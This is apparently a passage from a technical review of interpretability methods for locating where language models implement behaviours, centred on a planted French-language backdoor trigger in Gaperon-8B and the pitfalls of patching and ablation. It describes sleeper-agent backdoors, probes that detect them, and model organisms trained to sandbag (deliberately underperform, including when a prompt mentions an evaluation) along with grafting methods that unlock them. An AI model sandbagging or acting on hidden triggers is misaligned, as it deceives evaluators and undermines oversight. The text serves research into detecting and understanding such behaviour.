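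Other planted triggers may depend on fewer components. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that disrupting single attention heads in critical layers lowered the success rate of several triggers by 38–60 percentage points. These results are not directly comparable with the 3% in Gaperon-8B, which came from restoring heads in a corrupted run rather than disrupting them in a working one. They are still a reason not to assume that triggers depend on many heads in every model.

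Probes do detect some planted triggers. Anthropic tested them on "sleeper agents", models trained to pursue a harmful hidden goal when a trigger appears. Anthropic trained the probes on generic examples, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using any information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probes still scored above 99% at separating harmful from ordinary cases, where 50% is chance. Whether a probe detects a trigger probably depends on both the model and the contrast used to train the probe.

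A planted trigger may also fail to produce the intended behaviour. Antoun and colleagues tried Apertus, another open model family, whose pretraining data included 50 conversations with a trigger for German, each repeated twice. In preliminary tests, the released models did not respond to the trigger reliably, perhaps because there were so few examples.

Models also change language without a planted trigger, as *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* describes. Small groups of neurons help them keep track of the intended language. A trigger that causes harmful behaviour might work in another way, since safety training may normally suppress that behaviour.

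Antoun and colleagues expect the three stages of detecting the trigger, carrying the signal and producing the output to transfer to other models more readily than the particular layers involved. This prediction is reasonable but easy to meet, because any model that responds to a trigger must do all three somehow. Researchers would still need to measure how deep each stage lies in each new model and whether a single feed-forward layer dominates it.

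## Whether a successful intervention shows where the switch is

Suppose that a heatmap of Gaperon-8B singles out the feed-forward layer at depth 20, and that patching this layer makes the model write French. A researcher might then argue as follows:

1. The heatmap points to layer 20.
2. Changing layer 20 changes the language.
3. Therefore, the language switch is at layer 20.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because patching layer 12 or layer 25 might have worked just as well. The argument also needs the premise that the same kind of change works less well elsewhere. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) cite 17 papers that fit the general pattern of finding a candidate location, editing it and treating the expected change in behaviour as support for that location. These papers include the studies of gender bias and greater-than in GPT-2.

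### Editing facts in GPT-J

The objection comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues' *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They studied GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion parameters, using facts such as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the name of the university, restored the normal outputs of five adjacent feed-forward layers, and measured how much of the lost probability of "Spain" came back. To change the fact, they used ROME, a method that edits the output matrix of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as "Sweden". They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

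$$\text{edit success}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 99%.

ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J, because causal tracing had pointed to that region on average. If tracing shows where to edit, edits at layer 6 should work best on facts with a strong tracing effect there. Across 652 facts that the model knew, the correlation was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then tested how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predicted edit success:

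| Predictor | Variation in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The contrast between the first two rows is less informative than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so nearly all the variation between layers must come from that layer's poor result, leaving little for the tracing effect to explain. The high scores are better evidence for the objection, because an edit that works at almost any layer cannot show where the model stores a fact.

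Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, less than before, so the tracing effect could have explained more, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to produce the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses. The result was similar for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

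The researchers conclude that finding where the model carries a fact while it processes a prompt, as tracing does, is different from finding where an edit would best alter the answer. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from the others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also acknowledge a difficulty with this idea. Later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones, so where information enters the residual stream ought to matter.

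On this account, the tracing results could still be right about where GPT-J carries its facts. A successful edit just doesn't confirm them.

### Tests with a known location

Another possible explanation is that causal tracing identified the wrong layers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ruled this out by choosing the location themselves. They picked 10% of the neurons in two models at random and trained only those neurons' write directions on facts about invented authors. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either the same write directions or a different random 10%.

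Knowing the true location gave no measurable advantage. With one removal method in Llama-3.1-8B, the combined score for forgetting these facts and keeping others was 0.619 at the true location and 0.625 at the random one. None of the 16 comparisons, across two models, four methods and two measures, showed a significant difference.

These measures covered only the model's outputs straight after the change. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also tested whether the information would come back. They trained invented people's personal details into known weights and compared several removal methods with one that could change only those weights. For email addresses in a model with one billion parameters, the best of the other methods removed the details almost as well as the restricted one. However, its score for changing the right weights was only 0.515, where 0.5 is chance,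 compared with 0.915 for the restricted method.

The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the models on other people's details. Fewer of the removed email addresses resurfaced when the edits had been made at the true location, but for phone numbers and driver's licences the two methods resisted this attack equally well. Similarly, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that edits to the components that look up a fact held up better under retraining and when the format of the question changed.

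Two locations can therefore do equally well on a simple test but differ on a harder one. If ablating either of two layers stopped Gaperon-8B's French response, a researcher could train each ablated model a little further and check whether the response returned.

### Truthfulness and random attention heads

A comparison with random locations can also mislead, as Wang and Veitch found when they studied an earlier method for making a model more truthful. The method trains a linear probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B to tell true answers from false ones. It selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a vector, based on the average difference between true and false answers, to the output of each selected head.

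Wang and Veitch first compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of the same size. The selected heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random ones often had no noticeable effect. This result seems to supply the missing premise.

But the method uses the same activations to select the heads and to calculate the vectors. A head with an inaccurate probe may also get a poor vector, so the comparison may have measured the quality of the vectors instead of the importance of the heads. To separate the two, Wang and Veitch trained the best intervention they could find for each set of heads. In each layer, they changed the residual stream $r$ to

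$$r' = r + (a\cdot o)\sum_{k\in S} W_k b_k$$

where $o$ contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, $S$ is the set of chosen heads, and $W_k$ is the matrix through which head $k$ writes to the stream. Training adjusted $a$ and $b$ to make true answers more probable relative to false ones.

With these optimised interventions, the 16 random heads often did as well as the 16 selected ones, and both sets came close to the result of training all heads. The researchers then optimised 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them matched the result of training every head, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

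The formula restricts which heads those single-head interventions write through, but the factor $a\cdot o$ can depend on every head in the layer, so the interventions are less local than they sound. The same applies to interventions on the selected heads, so this does not explain why those heads lost their advantage.

The result shows that an effective intervention does not prove that the behaviour has a unique location, even when the intervention is tiny and works as well as possible. The selected heads may still carry information about truth, since they kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions and Wang and Veitch did not test whether the model needs them. The experiment also studied a general tendency in attention heads, not a triggered behaviour in feed-forward layers.

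Ordinary activation patching gives the experimenter less freedom, because it copies a state that the model produced on a real input. But a patch can also succeed at several points along one route, as in the toy network with two blocks, so the experimenter needs to compare it with patches at other layers too.

### A window for one-layer interventions

If interventions worked equally well everywhere, comparing layers would be pointless. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, explain why a change at one layer can restore a behaviour at some depths and fail at others. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test by a model that could do better. The researchers produced it in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with four kinds of "lock":

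| Lock | When the model answers wrongly | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | The prompt asks for wrong answers | No training |
| Fine-tuned | A password is missing | LoRA adapter |
| Reinforcement-learned | The prompt mentions an evaluation | Rewards for wrong answers under this condition |
| Circuit-broken | A password is missing | Fine-tuned lock, then training that disrupts the model's internal states |

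For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the residual stream at the last position over 40 questions, once with the lock active and once with honest answers. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $v_\ell$ they call the sandbagging axis. Their intervention, a graft, sets the stream's component along this axis to its average honest value and leaves everything else unchanged. The same operation steered Llama-3.1-8B between context and prior knowledge.

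The causal model has three assumptions. Early layers detect the condition and write a signal onto the axis. A later layer reads the axis and determines the answer, which it writes in other directions of the residual stream. No component after that layer both reads the axis and affects the answer.

In an invented example, the honest value on the axis is 0. When the lock is active, layers 8 and 12 each subtract 5 from it. Layer 20 reads the result and selects a wrong answer if it is below −3.

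| Graft after layer | Value that layer 20 reads | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No graft | −10 | Wrong |
| 10 | −5 | Wrong |
| 12 | 0 | Right |
| 19 | 0 | Right |
| 20 | −10 | Wrong |

The graft after layer 10 fails because layer 12 writes the signal again. The graft after layer 20 fails because the model has already chosen, and the wrong answer lies in directions that the graft does not touch. Anywhere in between, layer 20 reads the honest value. A single graft therefore works only if

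$$\ell_{\text{last write}}\le \ell\le \ell_{\text{first commit}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{first commit}}$ is the layer whose residual stream the commit reads, here layer 19. The limits are inclusive because the graft acts after layer $\ell$ has written to the stream and before the next layer reads it.

The window is empty if layers are still writing the signal after the model has begun to determine its answer, because no single graft can then be late enough to include the last write and early enough to change the answer. It is also empty if one layer writes the signal and determines the answer in a single step.

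Patching the entire residual stream has no upper limit of this kind, because it also copies the answer.

### How well the rule fits

Tan and colleagues trained each of the last three locks with five random seeds per model. With one prompted lock per model added, they had 33 runs without circuit breaking and 15 with it. They chose the best layer on 20 science questions and tested it on 100 others, counting a graft as successful if it recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy. A single graft succeeded in 28 of the 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. On a second set of science questions, grafts at the same layers succeeded in 25 runs, and median recovery fell to 82%.

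The lower limit of the window has good support. Across the 33 runs, the layer with the largest write to the axis, measured without any intervention, predicted the layer where grafting worked best (r = 0.84). In the median run, grafting worked best one layer after the largest write. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) provides separate evidence, using instructions that give a model a personality trait. In eight of nine model-trait combinations, the layer another team had chosen for steering was either the last layer where the instruction made a strong new contribution or the layer after it.

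The upper limit is harder to confirm. Tan and colleagues estimate the commit by finding the layer where prompts that lead to the same answer letter suddenly become more alike. In their per-run results, the best layer falls between the largest write and this estimated commit in only 18 of the 28 successful cases. The clearest exceptions are the three successful fine-tuned Mistral runs, where the estimated commits were at layers 16 to 19 but only grafts at layers 27 to 30 worked. Either the estimate missed the real commit or the rule does not describe these runs.

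The estimates would not have predicted every failure. In one fine-tuned Qwen run, the largest write was at layer 9 and the estimated commit at layer 19, yet no single graft worked. The rule better explains a failure in a Qwen run trained with reinforcement learning, where writes continued past the estimated commit. One graft recovered 44% in that run, while grafting every layer in the tested range recovered 95%. The causal model therefore plausibly explains why depth matters, but it does not yet reliably predict which layers will work.

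For the circuit-broken lock, single grafts failed at every layer in all 15 runs, with a median recovery of 2%. Grafting all the tested layers together never recovered more than 9%. After the extra training, each layer in a middle band rewrote the whole residual stream whenever the password was missing. The signal was no longer confined to one axis, and there was no gap between writing it and determining the answer. A model can therefore have a lock even when the intervention fails at every layer, because the intervention may be too simple for the mechanism.

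Tan and colleagues unlocked these models by storing what attention reads from the password and making it available in every layer. This restored full accuracy, but it amounts to showing the model the password, so it is little evidence of where the lock is. The same method worked just as well with a wrong password.

### A plateau marks a passage

In the invented example, the graft works at eight layers, from 12 to 19. Layers 13 to 18 only pass the signal along. A researcher who tested only layer 15 would see complete recovery and might conclude that layer 15 contained the lock.

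The real plateaus are often this wide. Across the 28 successful runs, a median of 6.5 layers each worked alone. In one fine-tuned Llama run, each of the 18 layers from 12 to 29 did. Some plateaus may extend further down, since Tan and colleagues tested only the upper two-thirds of each network.

*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) steered a model on computer security challenges and preregistered the prediction that steering would work best near layer 21. The results instead showed a plateau across a broad band of middle layers. One apparent improvement at layer 15 shrank from 3.4 to 2.3 percentage points when the number of random seeds rose from three to ten, so small differences within a plateau may not persist with more seeds.

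The edges of a plateau give some information about location. The lower edge suggests the layer by which the signal is complete, and the upper edge suggests the layer by which the model has used it. Neither edge identifies a component, because the graft, like a whole-stream patch, does not separate attention from the feed-forward layer.

A narrow peak isn't proof of a switch either. In one Mistral run, the intervention worked only at layer 30. Under the window rule, this would mean that the last write and the first commit were close together. The layer that wrote the signal, the layer that read it and the layer that first detected the missing password could still all be different.

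Running the graft at all 32 layers of Gaperon-8B would test the rule on a planted trigger. The model gathers the trigger at the last position in roughly layers 3 to 7, so grafts should start to work around there. They should stop working once later layers have turned the signal into French words. In the earlier Qwen3-4B result, adding a Chinese direction worked in the middle layers but not from layer 24 onwards, which would fit the expectation that interventions stop working before the end of the network.

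### Comparisons that a location claim needs

Gaperon-8B has only 32 feed-forward layers, so the same single-layer intervention can be tested at all of them rather than a sample. If the heatmap were no better than chance, the layer it highlights would have a 3% chance of being the one where the intervention works best. The comparison has to be repeated for each behaviour, because *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that the layers where steering works depend heavily on the concept. A good layer for one trigger may be a poor choice for another.

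There are 201,376 ways to choose five layers out of 32, so a claim about one group of five needs to be tested against a random sample of other groups of the same size. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, grafted five layers at a time in several locked models. They chose the five that brought the model's answers closest to its honest answers on training questions, then compared them with other choices. The table gives the recovery on new questions.

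| Lock and model | Five selected | Five random | All tested layers | Five worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 97% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Password, Llama-3-8B | 100% | 74% | 45% | 33% |
| Password, Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 82% | 95% | 0% |
| Prompted, Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 35% | 53% | −1% |

The selected layers did best every time, so location mattered. But randomly chosen layers recovered at least 74% for the password locks, which would be surprising if the lock were in five particular layers. When Le and colleagues repeated the selection with only five pairs of examples, the new set overlapped with the original by about 40% and worked equally well.

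A random control must also be a fair comparison. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tried to delete knowledge by editing selected features, but edits to several random features also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge. Because the random edits were incomplete and did not all damage the model to the same degree, the study could not establish whether this resistance came from the choice of features or the editing method.

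If the researcher trains or tunes the intervention at one location, they need to do the same amount of separate tuning at every alternative location, including tuning the dose. Wang and Veitch's first comparison lacked this control, and their conclusion reversed when they added it. Le and colleagues kept the type of graft fixed, so their table doesn't show what the random layers could achieve with the best possible intervention.

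Comparing an intervention at one location with the same intervention in all layers shows how much of the available effect that location accounts for. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) calls an effect localised if one third of the layers gives at least half of the full gain and each other third gives less than a quarter. In a model with seven billion parameters, its intervention improved accuracy by 43.7 points in the first third of the layers, 4.3 in the middle third and 0.5 in the last. Intervening in all layers improved it by 89.3 points. The first third narrowly missed half of that, so the study classed the effect as distributed. It warns that the result shows where the intervention works, not where the unmodified model goes wrong.

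Too many changes at once can disrupt the model, so the all-layer result is not always an upper limit. Grafting every tested layer did worse than the best single graft in 11 of Tan and colleagues' 33 runs, and in one Qwen run recovery fell from about 100% to 44%.

Patching different content into the same location tests whether a patch works only because it disturbs the layer. Le and colleagues replaced the sandbagging axis with a random direction and recovered about 0% in the fine-tuned locks, so their results depended more on the direction than on the exact choice of layers. For a French trigger, the matching control would patch in the layer's output from another passage without the trigger.

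Layers, like neurons, need to be tested on examples that were not used to choose them. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) chose layers on one half of its problems and tested them on the other half, using 5,000 random splits. The results supported a band of effective layers but not a single special layer. For one of the models tested, a band appeared in only 25.1% of the splits and did worse than other layers on the held-out problems.

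Even a layer that has the strongest effect in all these comparisons may not be where the decision arises. The final feed-forward layer of Gaperon-8B had the largest effect of any single component, but Kulumba and colleagues still describe it as a readout. An alternative with a weak effect can still matter, because other components may compensate when a researcher ablates it.

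## Backup components and artefacts of intervention

An ablation can hide a real switch if another component takes over from the missing one. A patch can make a component look like a switch when it is not, by changing the output through a route the model does not normally use.

### A toy network with a backup

In the toy network with two blocks, block A's signal makes block B add 5, which raises the logit difference from −2 to +3. We can now give the network a new block C as a backup. C adds 5 only when A's signal is present and B's output is missing. On a triggered input, ablation has these effects:

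| Ablated | B adds | C adds | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | +3 |
| B | 0 | 5 | +3 |
| C | 5 | 0 | +3 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Suppose A is an attention head and B and C are feed-forward layers. A researcher who ablated the feed-forward layers one at a time would report that none of them controls the behaviour. But B and C together pass the two-by-two test. Setting both to their untriggered states on a triggered input gives −2, and setting both to their triggered states on an untriggered input gives +3.

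Patching in the other direction would at least reveal B, because inserting its triggered state into an untriggered run recovers 100%. C is much harder to find because it adds 0 in both ordinary runs. Its heatmap cell is therefore blank, and patching it alone does nothing in either direction.

### Early evidence of self-repair

Researchers use the term self-repair when later components of a model compensate for an ablated one. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. They ablated each attention and feed-forward layer of their seven-billion-parameter model in turn on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer.

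After ablations in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this recovery came from late feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer but lowered it less after the ablation. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so dropout cannot be the general cause of self-repair, although earlier researchers had suspected it was.

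In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on general text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token.

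Some of the repair happened without any later attention or feed-forward layer. Ablating a head often shortens the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. If the logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it and the scale rises by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02, or about 9.7, so it falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

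A few feed-forward neurons also did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons normally counteracted the head's output and did so less once the head was removed. The neurons involved changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

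### Dormant backups and standing counterweights

More recent papers disagree about whether backups lie dormant the way C does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. Ablating the three main name-copying heads changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations.

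Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone as an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main components already removed, and rank candidates by the increase.

This ranking separated the eight backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best attribution method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage instead lowered the score to 0.40, so the backups depended on which heads were missing, not just on how badly the model was damaged. The method needs a known main component to start from, and the experiments covered attention heads, not feed-forward layers.

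Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation usually comes from a standing counterweight, a component that pushes against the main one even in ordinary runs. Ablating the main component removes the reason for this push. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and identified one or two feed-forward neurons in each model as the core. Swapping the core's activations for those from the opposite statement removed 53–57% of the effect on the answer.

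They then varied the core's activation gradually. On their scale, a dose $\lambda$ of +1 is the ordinary activation, −1 is the activation from the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. Block C would do nothing at first and then switch on, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is component $r$'s contribution to the right answer, and $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

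This is good evidence for gradual compensation on this task. It is weaker evidence about how common dormant backups are, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose write directions favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach also followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues' method compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish a gradual response from a sudden one.

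How a researcher should search depends on whether the component is a counterweight or a dormant backup. A signed score in the intact model can reveal a counterweight, because a counterweight already opposes the behaviour, but a dormant backup shows up only after something else fails.

Layers often oppose each other in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Feed-forward layers did most of the reversing. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer often pushed in the direction of the missing output instead, especially early in the network.

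A layer's direct contribution can overstate its final influence. But the pattern was absent in GPT-2, where researchers first documented backup heads, so it cannot explain all self-repair.

### Redundant on one prompt and necessary on another

A component can also seem unimportant because the researcher ablates it on the wrong input. A small 2026 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B used prompts that listed four fruits, repeated three and left the model to supply the fourth. The answer was "Mango" on one prompt, with a logit difference of +9.35 in its favour, and "Orange" on the other, with a difference of −10.72.

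Setting all of layer 12's attention output to zero left 92.6% of the difference on the "Mango" prompt. On the "Orange" prompt, the same ablation left almost no preference (+0.08). Copying this attention output from the "Mango" run into the "Orange" run recovered 80% of the gap. A researcher who had ablated the layer only on the "Mango" prompt would have missed its influence.

The difference may be due to backup components or to the wording of the prompts. The "Mango" prompt repeats the fruits in their original order, so the model could answer by copying the next item on the list, whereas the "Orange" prompt breaks that order. The experiment used a single pair of prompts, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

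### Two sufficient causes and broken chains

Mueller connects these failures to overdetermination, an old problem in the philosophy of causation. On the counterfactual theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing just one of the rocks would not have prevented the break, so the theory implies that neither rock caused it.

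Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. This is preemption, and blocks B and C follow the same pattern, with C as the backup. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the first cause and miss the backup. That holds when the backup is incomplete, as in most of the experiments on language models. But C replaces B perfectly, so ablating either block alone does not change the behaviour, and simple ablation misses both.

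Overdetermination matches Heimersheim and Nanda's case in which either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, so only inserting a triggered state reveals them. Mueller therefore recommends both removing active components and activating inactive ones. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components usually add up, so each component has some measurable influence.

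Causal dependence is also not always transitive. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

The same can happen between layers. Suppose that layer 10 adds 3 to the French score and also causes layer 20 to subtract 3. Changing layer 10 changes layer 20, and changing layer 20 alone changes the score, but changing layer 10 leaves the score the same. Experiments showing that one layer affects a second, and that the second affects the output, therefore do not establish that the first affects the output. The inference is safer if the first layer's whole effect must pass through the middle component, as with the whole residual stream, but this is rarely true of a single neuron.

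### Zero, mean and resample ablation

A component can look like a switch because of the choice between zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation, which replaces the component's value with its value on another input.

Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale shows why. If a neuron's activation is $a_1$ with the trigger and $a_0$ without it, replacing it with a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2v-a_1-a_0}{a_1-a_0}$$

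Three invented neurons receive very different doses when a researcher sets them to zero:

| Activation with trigger | Activation without trigger | Dose from zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 4 | −9 |
| 5 | −3 | −0.25 |

A dose of −1 would return each neuron to its untriggered state. Zero ablation pushes the second neuron far past that state, since this neuron hardly responds to the trigger. If ablating it stops the French response, the neuron may be necessary for writing French, but the result does not show that it encodes whether the trigger is present. For the third neuron, zero ablation removes only part of the trigger's effect.

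Zero ablation can also disturb normalisation. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had the largest direct effect. Zero ablation reduced the scale of the residual stream on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping to predict that token. They advise either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation.

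Replacing activations with their average can also create an unnatural state. Mueller describes a pair of neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, which the pair never reaches. Resample ablation uses a real state from another input, but it also brings in unrelated information from that input. McGrath and colleagues recommend a reasonably large sample because individual replacements varied so much in their study. The most informative replacement for testing a trigger is usually the value from a matched input without the trigger, with other values used as a check.

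### Patches that activate a dormant route

Even a value from a real input can create an unnatural state, which may explain the negative scores in Gaperon-8B's middle layers. The risk is greater when a researcher patches only one direction within a layer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units that outputs its input unchanged. The table shows the result of patching information from input 5 into a run on input 1.

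| Unit | Weight on output | Value on input 1 | Value on input 5 | Value after patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The patch copies the sum of units 1 and 2, which is 5, and leaves their difference at 1, so their values become 3 and 2 and the output becomes 5. Unit 1 has no effect on the output and unit 2 is always zero on ordinary inputs, so copying both units completely would leave the output at 1. The patch still makes the two units seem to carry the input, which the original study calls an interpretability illusion.

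This artefact can arise in feed-forward layers because many activation directions don't affect the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, each layer's output matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect. A trained direction can combine one of these, which differs between the inputs, with a normally dormant direction that can change the answer.

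On the task with John and Mary, researchers trained a direction in the eighth feed-forward layer to make the model behave as if the first two names had swapped places. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% without the part of the direction that the output matrix discards, and copying the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened the original answer. The researchers found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the patch's success is weak evidence of what the layer has learned. They suggest that the same mechanism explains why edits to facts work at almost any layer.

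Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the term "illusion" and the test for it. In the three-unit network, unit 3 does carry the input. If a researcher removes the part of its direction that the output weights discard, however, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect, so the test would wrongly reject unit 3. Wu and colleagues regard the supposed illusions as ordinary facts about how networks spread information across units.

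They also point out that the trained direction reversed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, and that in the separate experiment on facts, the original researchers trained and tested each direction on the same pair. The original researchers had already responded to part of this criticism. They argue that several components share the name task, so a reduction of nearly half is large for one component. They also tested the direction on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the GPT-2 small result.

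Despite their dispute, both teams' results imply that the feed-forward layer in GPT-2 normally carries little information about the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues trained their own directions, patching the attention output in layer 8 gave the expected answer in about 48% of cases, while patching the feed-forward output never did.

The objection does show that removing the discarded part is not a sufficient test on its own. A researcher should also patch the whole layer and check how much the remaining part of the direction varies on ordinary inputs. If patching one direction has a large effect, patching the whole layer has none and the remaining part hardly varies, the patch has probably activated a dormant route. Patching the whole layer could also have no effect because two real signals within it cancel each other out, though the original researchers consider this unlikely in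 so many layers.

### What the checks cost

For the 32 feed-forward layers of Gaperon-8B, the main checks need the following numbers of modified runs per input pair, apart from the runs that record the replacement values:

| Check | Error it reduces | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate each layer once | Starting point | 32 |
| Patch each layer in both directions | Missing a component that has a backup | 64 |
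| Try 15 replacement values for each layer | Mistaking an effect of one unusual value for a switch | 480 |
| Ablate every pair of layers | Missing a layer and its single backup | 496 |
| Ablate every group of three | Missing a layer with two backups | 4,960 |

Testing every pair of layers on 100 input pairs would take 49,600 runs, which is feasible for single-token predictions. Testing every possible group would take over four billion runs per input pair. If the researcher already suspects one layer, Gong and colleagues' method can search the other 31 for backups with 64 runs. Otherwise, a greedy search can keep the most influential layer ablated, retest the others and repeat, although it may miss two layers that matter only together.

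Joint ablation can also give a false positive, because removing several layers may damage the model too much for it to write French at all. Substituting values from matched untriggered inputs reduces this risk, and so does comparing the result with the effect of removing other groups that cause similar damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads to find 16 suitable comparisons.

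Lasnier and colleagues suggest that Gaperon-8B has other ways to produce French without the attention heads that the trigger shares with ordinary French text. Researchers could keep those heads ablated and remove each feed-forward layer in turn to test whether one of those layers is the backup.

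## Neuron groups and single neurons

A feed-forward layer that passes these checks still contains thousands of neurons. A single neuron, a small group, or most of the layer might control the behaviour, and ablating the whole layer cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers disagree about whether individual neurons are worth examining.

### Why researchers turned to learned features

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Ryzhenkov and Volkov give the example of a neuron that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a neuron like this also responded to Gaperon-8B's Latin trigger, its activation alone would not show that the trigger was present. Ablating it might stop the French response, but could also disrupt how the model handles citations.

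The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. On this view, the natural unit is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and researchers need to train a sparse autoencoder to find it.

Early measurements seemed to support this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two from 2023. Anthropic's raters gave the median neuron in a small one-layer model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

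Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two further reasons researchers moved away from neurons. The way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

Learned features also have a drawback, because they come from a second network that only approximates the model. On layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, for example, a feature from one sparse autoencoder usually produced French, but a feature from another rarely did. Neurons are part of the model itself, so two research teams studying the same model have the same neurons to examine.

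### The case for neurons in late 2026

Arora and colleagues reported in January 2026 that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. In October and November, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that most neurons are also readable.

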